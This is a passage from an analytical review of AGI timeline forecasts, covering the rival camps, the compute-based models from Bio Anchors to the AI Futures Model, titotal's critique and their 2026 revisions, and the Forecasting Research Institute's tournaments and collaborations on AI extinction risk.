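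The objection is convincing about the speed of takeoff. The cortex uses a better learning method, but that doesn't mean the method works badly until the last piece is in place and then works extremely well. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His broader claim, that AGI may not be an LLM, doesn't depend on a two-year takeoff.

Byrnes told Liron that LLMs struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done before, though he admitted some surprise at how much they can do. Models' recent progress on unsolved mathematical problems counts against his claim about unfamiliar tasks, but it is little evidence about whether AI could run a company for years.

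### Capability comes quickly, use comes slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes the delay more to how long organisations take to use AI than to what it can do in a laboratory. Firms have to satisfy regulators, work out who is liable for mistakes and reorganise jobs. Physical industries also need robots and factories. Past technologies with such broad uses took decades to transform economies, and a firm's measured productivity can stall at first while it pays for the reorganisation.

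Several studies that Sarma and colleagues review fit this account. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025, though they believed they had been 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. These studies all predate the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about those agents, but the METR trial does show that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

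Patel, who expects "actual AGI" in a decade or two, rejects slow diffusion as an explanation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he calls it "cope" for abilities that the models don't have. He told Amodei that employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year despite the trouble of hiring them. An AI worker should be easier to take on, because it can read a firm's files in minutes and an employer can copy one that already works well, so if firms still prefer people, the AI probably can't do the job.

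Amodei's position is somewhere between theirs. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. But he also said that large customers were slow to adopt a product that developers could install at once, because lawyers, security staff and managers all had to approve it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come a year or two after powerful AI, or five years at most. Patel's argument works well against a delay of decades but less well against one of a few years.

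A forecaster who expects AI to be adopted slowly can accept almost any date for AGI itself. Slow adoption gives regulators and firms time to learn from accidents, but it only helps with harm that comes through adoption. If capability advanced quickly inside a company while the outside economy barely changed, outsiders would see very little of the progress. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying.

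### Similar dates, opposite risks

LeCun and Byrnes both think LLMs are the wrong route, and their dates overlap in the early 2030s. But Byrnes thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is likely, while LeCun argued in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI poses no existential threat. Comparing only their dates would hide this disagreement.

Byrnes's 2023 essay discusses the writer Sarah Constantin, who called her post "Why I am not an AI doomer" because she didn't expect larger LLMs to lead to AGI soon. She still agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default and that preventing this might be impossible. A later date doesn't make AGI safer unless people use the extra time well. If the question is about extinction by 2100, moving AGI from 2030 to 2045 still leaves more than half a century in which it could happen, and the kind of system AGI is could change the answer much more than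 the delay.

### Which predictions separate the views

The table lists forecasts that at least one rival camp would dispute, and one in the last row that all of them accept.

| Assumption | Forecast | Stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present methods suffice | AI may build its successor on its own within one to two years (Amodei) | January 2026 |
| Present methods suffice | Self-improvement starts within 2–10 years and causes a profound jump (AI Futures Project) | 2025 |
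| A component is missing | Human-level AI takes several years or a decade, and isn't an LLM (LeCun, in Sarma and colleagues) | October 2024 |
| A component is missing | Nobody solves continual learning within the next few years (Patel, in Transformer) | June 2025 |
| A brain-like design wins | No LLM ever builds a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue unaided (Byrnes) | June 2025 |
| A brain-like design wins | Superintelligence follows the new design's first impressive results within two years (Byrnes) | June 2025 |
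| Use is slow | The economy takes decades to change, whatever AI can do (Narayanan and Kapoor, in Sarma and colleagues) | April 2025 |
| **Shared by all** | LLMs keep improving on tests, spread further and give researchers some help | 2025–2026 |

Another benchmark record therefore does very little to settle the argument. Even *A Bear Case* (2025), which argues that no known line of improvement is enough to reach AGI, predicts continued progress. The forecast about an AI-run company is much more useful because a single success would refute Byrnes, though his "never" can't be confirmed by any particular date.

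*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree more than their reputations suggest. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes what both expect before "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, both expect AI to spread gradually and to speed up research without transforming it, because automating one step leaves another as the bottleneck. They also expect AI to work mostly as a tool and to be unable to operate alone for long. Slow change so far therefore doesn't favor either forecast. The expectation that AI can't operate alone for long already looks doubtful, since agents now often finish day-long jobs, and if a day counts as "long", both forecasts were wrong on this point.

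### RAND's archetypes and cruxes

In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI from present methods in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs more than scaling. Sarma and colleagues put this group's dates in the mid-2030s to 2040s if targeted innovations are enough, and in the 2050s or later if deep learning itself hits a limit. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for capability but expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

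Behind the archetypes are three cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's dates:

- **Capability:** whether present architectures can reach AGI with more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs costing $10 billion or more, and ask whether the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems well. They add that nobody yet has a test that reliably tells real generalisation from clever pattern-matching.
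- **Diffusion:** how fast AGI would change the economy. They doubt that evidence from current AI can settle this, because a slow start fits both a slow transformation and the early stage of a fast one.
- **Takeoff:** how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does, though more automation might only be what it takes to keep progress at its present pace. Most of the relevant data belongs to the companies.

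Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may also expect very different rates of change, because the term has more than one definition. Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and counts decades or more as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, which would be extraordinarily fast by any past standard.

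The cruxes are more useful than the archetypes. The review describes two positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on takeoff, which makes twelve combinations, but its summary table has only four rows. Some prominent forecasters fit badly, though Sarma and colleagues call the archetypes ideal types and say that individuals may mix them. Byrnes thinks LLMs won't suffice, which puts him among the paradigm shift advocates, but he allows for superintelligence by 2030 and expects a very sharp takeoff. Patel's date matches the nearer-term group of paradigm shift advocates, but his view of diffusion is closer to the maximalists'. Amodei is the review's model maximalist, yet he expects a soft takeoff and some delay in use. LeCun is its main example of a paradigm shift advocate, but his "several years if not a decade" from 2024 falls mostly before the mid-2030s, when even the nearer-term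 group's dates begin.

The bigger omission from the three cruxes is the danger that people could not control the AI they had built, which is what Byrnes and LeCun disagree about most. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts by the consequences they expect. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can easily overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humanity probably loses control of superintelligence and dies out or never regains power. In the replacement doctrine, AI mainly takes over human work. This sorting separates LeCun from Byrnes, but it groups Byrnes with people who expect LLMs to cause the same disaster and who would look for the warning signs in a completely different place.

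## How timeline models turn assumptions into dates

To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster who thinks present methods are enough still has to estimate how far those methods have to go and how fast developers are progressing. A timeline model puts numbers on both estimates and calculates a date from them. Three of the best-known models build on each other: Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, and the AI Futures Model, which came out in December 2025 and has had several revisions since.

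### The basic calculation

All three models measure progress in effective compute. A training run takes a certain number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and effective compute adjusts that number for better algorithms. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half the FLOPs, each FLOP now counts double. With both growth rates written as yearly multiples, the calculation is:

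years until the target = log₁₀(effective compute required ÷ effective compute available now) ÷ log₁₀(compute growth × efficiency growth)

Suppose AGI requires a million times more effective compute than today's best system used, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 6 ÷ 1.08 = 5.6 years. If compute grows 2.5x a year and efficiency 1.3x, effective compute grows 3.25x a year and the gap takes 11.7 years to close.

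A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 11 months at the faster pace and about two years at the slower one. An error in the growth rate compounds every year, so it matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the same two growth assumptions give dates 12 years apart instead of six.

### Biological Anchors

Forecasters were already using the brain as a benchmark when Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote her report. According to the AI Futures Project, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, based on how many operations per second a brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train AGI, which is far more than it takes to run it.

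Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative system would need, so she made several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest counted all the computation done by animal brains over the whole of evolution, and treated the contribution of every animal except nematodes as negligible.

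Cotra then projected how much effective compute developers could afford in each future year, by multiplying three quantities:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOPs per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In Bio Anchors, the probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the sum of the weights assigned to the compute requirements that effective compute has passed by then. The median date was around 2050, or 2053 in the version Scott Alexander discusses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten.

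The anchors drew most of the criticism but turned out to matter little. Alexander finds that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates, because the very high and very low guesses roughly cancel out. He can't tell whether this was due to sound method or luck.

Algorithmic efficiency was the weak point, and Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on it. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. The best 2019 system needed 44 times fewer FLOPs than AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, to reach the same accuracy. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of roughly 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3x, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not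 for a transformative system that nobody has trained yet.

### How the inputs compare with later data

Alexander draws on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Davidson's assumptions mostly match Cotra's. The row for physical compute is derived from the other two rows.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
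| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of a FLOP were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not include longer training runs. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

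Her downward adjustment explains only part of that. If she had used the 1.7x from Hernandez and Brown unchanged, effective compute would have grown 4.7x a year, still less than half of Epoch AI's figure. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the easy savings on AlexNet's task, but they had much more left to find at the frontier.

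A reader replying to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if the efficiency figure had been higher, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander answered that hers was the only study of its kind at the time, so she had little room to choose. The reader pointed out that in 2022, when Cotra moved her own median to 2040, she listed about five changes to the model, and none was simply a higher efficiency figure. Those changes show that the model had room for earlier dates, but they are much weaker evidence that she avoided them on purpose or by instinct. The same suspicion would be hard to disprove about any forecast.

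Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, makes a less speculative criticism, which is that Cotra's model was overconfident because she treated the growth rates as single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Drawing efficiency growth from a wide range would have raised the chance of an early date and shown readers how much depended on one thinly researched number.

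Even with hindsight, that number is hard to pin down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

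C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varies. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

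Only three families of models had enough data to estimate k, with four models in each. Two gave savings of 4x and 5x a year, and the third gave 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. If physical compute grows 3.6x a year, a gap of six orders of magnitude closes in about 11 years at the bottom of that range, 4.5 years at the central estimate and under three years at the top. Cotra's 1.3x is within the range, but near the bottom. Ho and colleagues also had to assume, without enough data to check, that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs.

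The compute figures have a problem too, because AI companies rarely publish them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. He is the company's chief science officer, so he has the real numbers. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ in 2020, six years of growth at 3.6x would lead to about 2 × 10²⁶, and six years at Cotra's 2.8x to about 5 × 10²⁵. For most of one leading company's models, then, her old rate fits better than the newer one. (The comparison is rough, since GPT-3 was the largest model of its day and most of these Claude models are not.)

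If outsiders overestimate how much compute went into a model, they may underestimate how much algorithms contributed, because they can observe the model's ability and would credit too much of it to compute. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year wouldn't change their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, but if the factor grew each year, they would underestimate that rate. This matters for forecasts because money and electricity directly limit compute but not ideas.

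A single quantity like effective compute may not be enough to describe progress in recent models. Kaplan compares pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with a capability index. As IT之家 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, less than o1. o1's higher score comes largely from reinforcement learning, which Cotra's model doesn't treat separately.

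GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs of pre-training to stay on the trend of earlier GPT models, but it used less than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Total compute spending hasn't slowed. It is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But those totals include experiments and serving customers, so they don't show the size of any single training run. Cotra's formula uses spending on the largest run, which is no longer a good proxy for companies' total compute use.

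### Davidson's model of AI speeding up research

In Biological Anchors, algorithms improve at a rate that the forecaster chooses in advance. Davidson made that rate depend on AI itself. His model divides AI research and development into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. The calculation then repeats in a loop:

1. Effective compute determines what share of research tasks AI can do.
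2. That share, together with the computing power available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the total research effort.
3. Research effort improves algorithms and chips.
4. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The third step uses a semi-endogenous growth model, a tool from economics in which more research brings faster progress but each further gain takes more work. A common form is:

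growth rate of efficiency = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

R is research effort, A is the efficiency reached so far, and c is a constant. λ measures how well extra researchers add up, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R grows slowly and the rising A holds progress back. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so R rises in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next one. If β is larger, progress slows down even with no human involved. Experiments also need computing power, and extra AI researchers can't fully make up for a shortage of it, so a λ larger than β isn't enough to guarantee acceleration.

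The other key input is the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's central estimate of this gap was four orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten reports that adding the feedback loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while the AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose.

Updating the growth rates in Davidson's model to Epoch AI's figures moves its date for AGI from 2040 only to late 2034. Crox got 2030 by also assuming that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which reduced the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOPs to about 2 × 10³². The lower requirement accounted for the rest of the change and also offset his assumption that growth would slow after 2025. Alexander presents 2030 as the model's result with Epoch AI's figures and takes it as a sign that correcting the growth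 rates would have been enough, but the date also depends on the lower requirement.

The 2.5% is a guess, but the model needs some estimate of where the present lies on its scale. Nobody has a good way to count research tasks or to decide when AI can "do" one. For example, a system may write an experiment's code well but still need a person to notice that the experiment was pointless.

### METR's time horizon

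The AI Futures Project wanted to replace comparisons with the brain by measurements of what AI can do. It chose METR's time horizon, which comes mostly from software tasks. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success on a task that takes people t hours = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

The 50% time horizon is h, because at t = h the formula gives one half. This β, which is separate from the one in the growth model, sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β equals 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an AI that succeeds on 50% of eight-hour tasks succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, and the AI may finish them in minutes.

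Horizons correlate fairly well with broader measures of ability. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But both measures rely on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts performance in an ordinary office.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-authored the AI Futures Model, calls the horizon trend the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it. He notes that the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the short ones. The curve-fitting can also lower a model's horizon when the model improves. If it gets better only at short tasks, the fitted curve becomes steeper and may cross 50% at a shorter task length, even though the model is no worse at any task.

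Cost also limits horizon measurement. To measure a one-month horizon, METR has to pay skilled people to do tasks that take them a month. Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, when forecasters would most want to know whether growth was speeding up.

### Why the same data fit several curves

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 3 hours and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon must grow by a factor of 56, which is 5.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling that takes 41 months, and at four months per doubling it takes 23. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, it takes only 18, because the total time for n doublings is:

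4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months

However large n gets, this total never exceeds 40 months. On the shrinking schedule, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that shrink by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 10 hours | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 36 | 106 hours | 1,536 hours | 11 million hours |
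| 40 | 157 hours | 3,072 hours | infinite |

After a year, the last two columns differ by less than a third, which is well within the uncertainty on a single model's horizon. Two years later, they differ by a factor of more than 7,000. A forecaster with only one year of data would have no strong statistical reason to prefer either curve.

METR's data gave a doubling time of seven months over the longer record and four months from 2024 on. Epoch AI estimates that METR's trend sped up by 40% starting in October 2024, and finds a 90% speed-up in its own capability index starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

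Two explanations for the speed-up fit the same past data but lead to different forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo favoured the explanation that companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. They could multiply that spending quickly only while it was a small share of the total, so growth should fall back towards its old rate. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that the faster pace was instead the start of a rapid rise in the horizon to infinity.

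The choice of measure can even change the apparent shape of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends on the measure. For example, frontier models improve in a straight line on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, by 0.55 units a year, but their formula for converting the scores to time horizons turns the same progress into exponential growth, with a doubling about every four months. Lewis's argument still allows forecasts of a particular measure, but forecasters have to explain why a given value of it would amount to AGI.

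### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Model relates horizons to effective compute instead of extending the horizon trend directly through calendar time. It uses this relation to estimate how much effective compute is needed to reach the horizon an Automated Coder requires. Forecasts of chips, researchers and AI assistance then determine when a company will have that much. If investment slows, the date moves later even if the relation between compute and horizon stays the same.

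By default, the model makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. The AI Futures Project reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which an ordinary exponential never does. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't establish when growth should become faster than exponential. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to an ordinary exponential moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time as well gave 2030.

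After the Automated Coder, the model tracks research taste, which is skill in choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with unlimited free programmers would still have limited chips for experiments, so it would gain a lot from choosing better experiments. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers in taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary.

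From that point, AI improves itself with no human researchers, and the result depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out. The model represents this with a ratio b, the time AI's research speedup takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is 0.7, as in the earlier model for the AI 2027 scenario, and the first doubling takes six months, then any number of doublings fits into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20 months, until progress reaches a physical limit. In the new model's median case, b is 1.2 when better taste is the only source of progress, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings still get faster. Growth in computing power can also keep takeoff going when taste alone wouldn't.

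The model runs many simulations, each with different values for its inputs, and reports the spread of dates. The modelers say that data support only some of those values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the output to reach their final forecasts. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

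### titotal's critique and what changed

Lifland had reason to expect mistakes, because in June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal had published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. One of its points was that if each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite on a nearly fixed date, however capable AI is at the start. In the example above, starting with a horizon of 3 minutes instead of 3 hours puts the AI 60 times further from the target. It reaches the target two years later if every doubling takes four months, but only ten months later if each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. In the second case, the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't change. The date from a model like this can therefore seem to come from measurements of AI when it comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

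titotal also objected that the evidence for this shape was thin, and that the model's formula for how much AI was already speeding up research gave implausible results. Lifland replied publicly that some of the errors were real and corrected them. He continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth as a serious possibility, on the theoretical ground that horizons must eventually become infinite.

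Both sides had a point about the curve. The theoretical argument is a good reason to include it among the possibilities, but the data then available couldn't show that the bend had begun, let alone how sharp it was. The criticism of the research speed-up had a clearer result, because the December 2025 model treats the speed-up very differently.

For the superhuman coder, a somewhat stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, the date from median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

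| Change | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- |
| Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly horizon growth | about 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a limit | about 1 year later |

The two years in the first row had more than one cause. The old model left out diminishing returns. If AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, which amounts to setting β to zero in the growth formula. The model also overestimated how much partly capable AI would speed up research. About half of that excess came from a programming bug and the rest from an optimistic way of interpolating between the present and full automation. Anyone who studied the model's code carefully enough could have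 found these errors the day it came out, without any new evidence about AI.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely test influential timeline models, as they do in climate science and macroeconomics. titotal's critique is a good argument for this, because a volunteer found serious faults in a model that many people had already used to think about the next few years. Some of the faults were arithmetic errors rather than differences of opinion about AI.

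### The 2026 revisions

The rebuilt model still needed an estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated pace of four months each. He may well have been right about Opus, but the forecast date is not very firmly tied to the measurements if his impression of one product can move it that far.

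By August the authors agreed that this was a serious weakness, and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

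months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. That gives 4.2 doublings over 21 months and a date of May 2028. The required uplift is easier to reason about than a required horizon, but the present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would delay it to spring 2030. Programmers in the METR trial felt faster while working more slowly, which is a good reason not to rely on the employees' figure.

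METR's study of Anthropic in November was a much harder test of the timeline model. AP reports that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

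They responded by keeping only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x by November is slower growth than was typical in the first set. Simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

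Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model whose structure is sound but whose inputs are uncertain. It is less reliable when the model gave the observation a probability near zero, because the few simulations that match the observation have the most extreme inputs. If the surprise came from a fault in the equations, those simulations contain the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

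## What structured debate between forecasters has found

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether some of the disagreement about AI persists because forecasters haven't heard each other's best arguments. It brought together people with very different estimates of the danger and gave them time and incentives to argue well. In both a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023, the two sides ended nearly as far apart as they started.

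### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next they joined mixed teams, where superforecasters and experts had to explain their reasoning to each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's written arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

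The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better. They could not award an accuracy prize for forecasts of extinction by 2100, so they also asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and rewarded those who came close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this method, called reciprocal scoring, in a randomised experiment. Forecasters rewarded for predicting each other's answers were as accurate about real outcomes as forecasters rewarded for accuracy itself, and both groups beat a control group. This result is encouraging, but it covers only outcomes that the experimenters could check. If the whole crowd is wrong about 2100, reciprocal scoring still rewards people for predicting the crowd's answer.

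Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, nearly six times the median superforecaster's 2.13%. For extinction, the experts' estimate was eight times higher. The experts also gave higher chances of extinction from nuclear war and biological threats, but the gap was much larger for AI. The groups were closer on near-term progress. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and superforecasters by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions settled so far.

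Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in forecasts after four months of discussion would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

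The overestimates are good evidence that the worried participants misjudged their colleagues. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people would show the same difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. That could be because most participants gave low estimates, and it is easier to guess what a group thinks if you agree with it.

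Critics' simpler explanation was that the debate wasn't very good. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant wrote that team activity declined over the months. Another had spent so long among people who worried about AI that he had forgotten that some intelligent people thought recent progress was mostly hype, and was unprepared to argue with them.

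### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these complaints. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the main account of the project.

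The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned group, some of whom also had strong public records on short-range questions.

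The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and the organisers paid them by the hour. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side to try to summarise each other's views and find cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when online discussions turned hostile.

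| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed slightly, from 250-fold to 167-fold, but debate caused little of this change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, just after GPT-4 came out. The same person held the concerned group's median forecast before and after the project, and moved from 25% to 20% because of events in the news. Without that change, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

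A few participants did change their forecasts in response to the discussion. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. One sceptic raised their forecast out of concern about a dangerous period when AI is gaining control but is not yet clearly superior. Some of the other sceptics raised their forecasts, and some lowered them.

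Part of the gap comes from how hard it would be to kill everyone. The concerned group gave a median probability of 32% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%. The sceptics thought this was about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, but the two medians still differed by a factor of 32.

### How to score a crux
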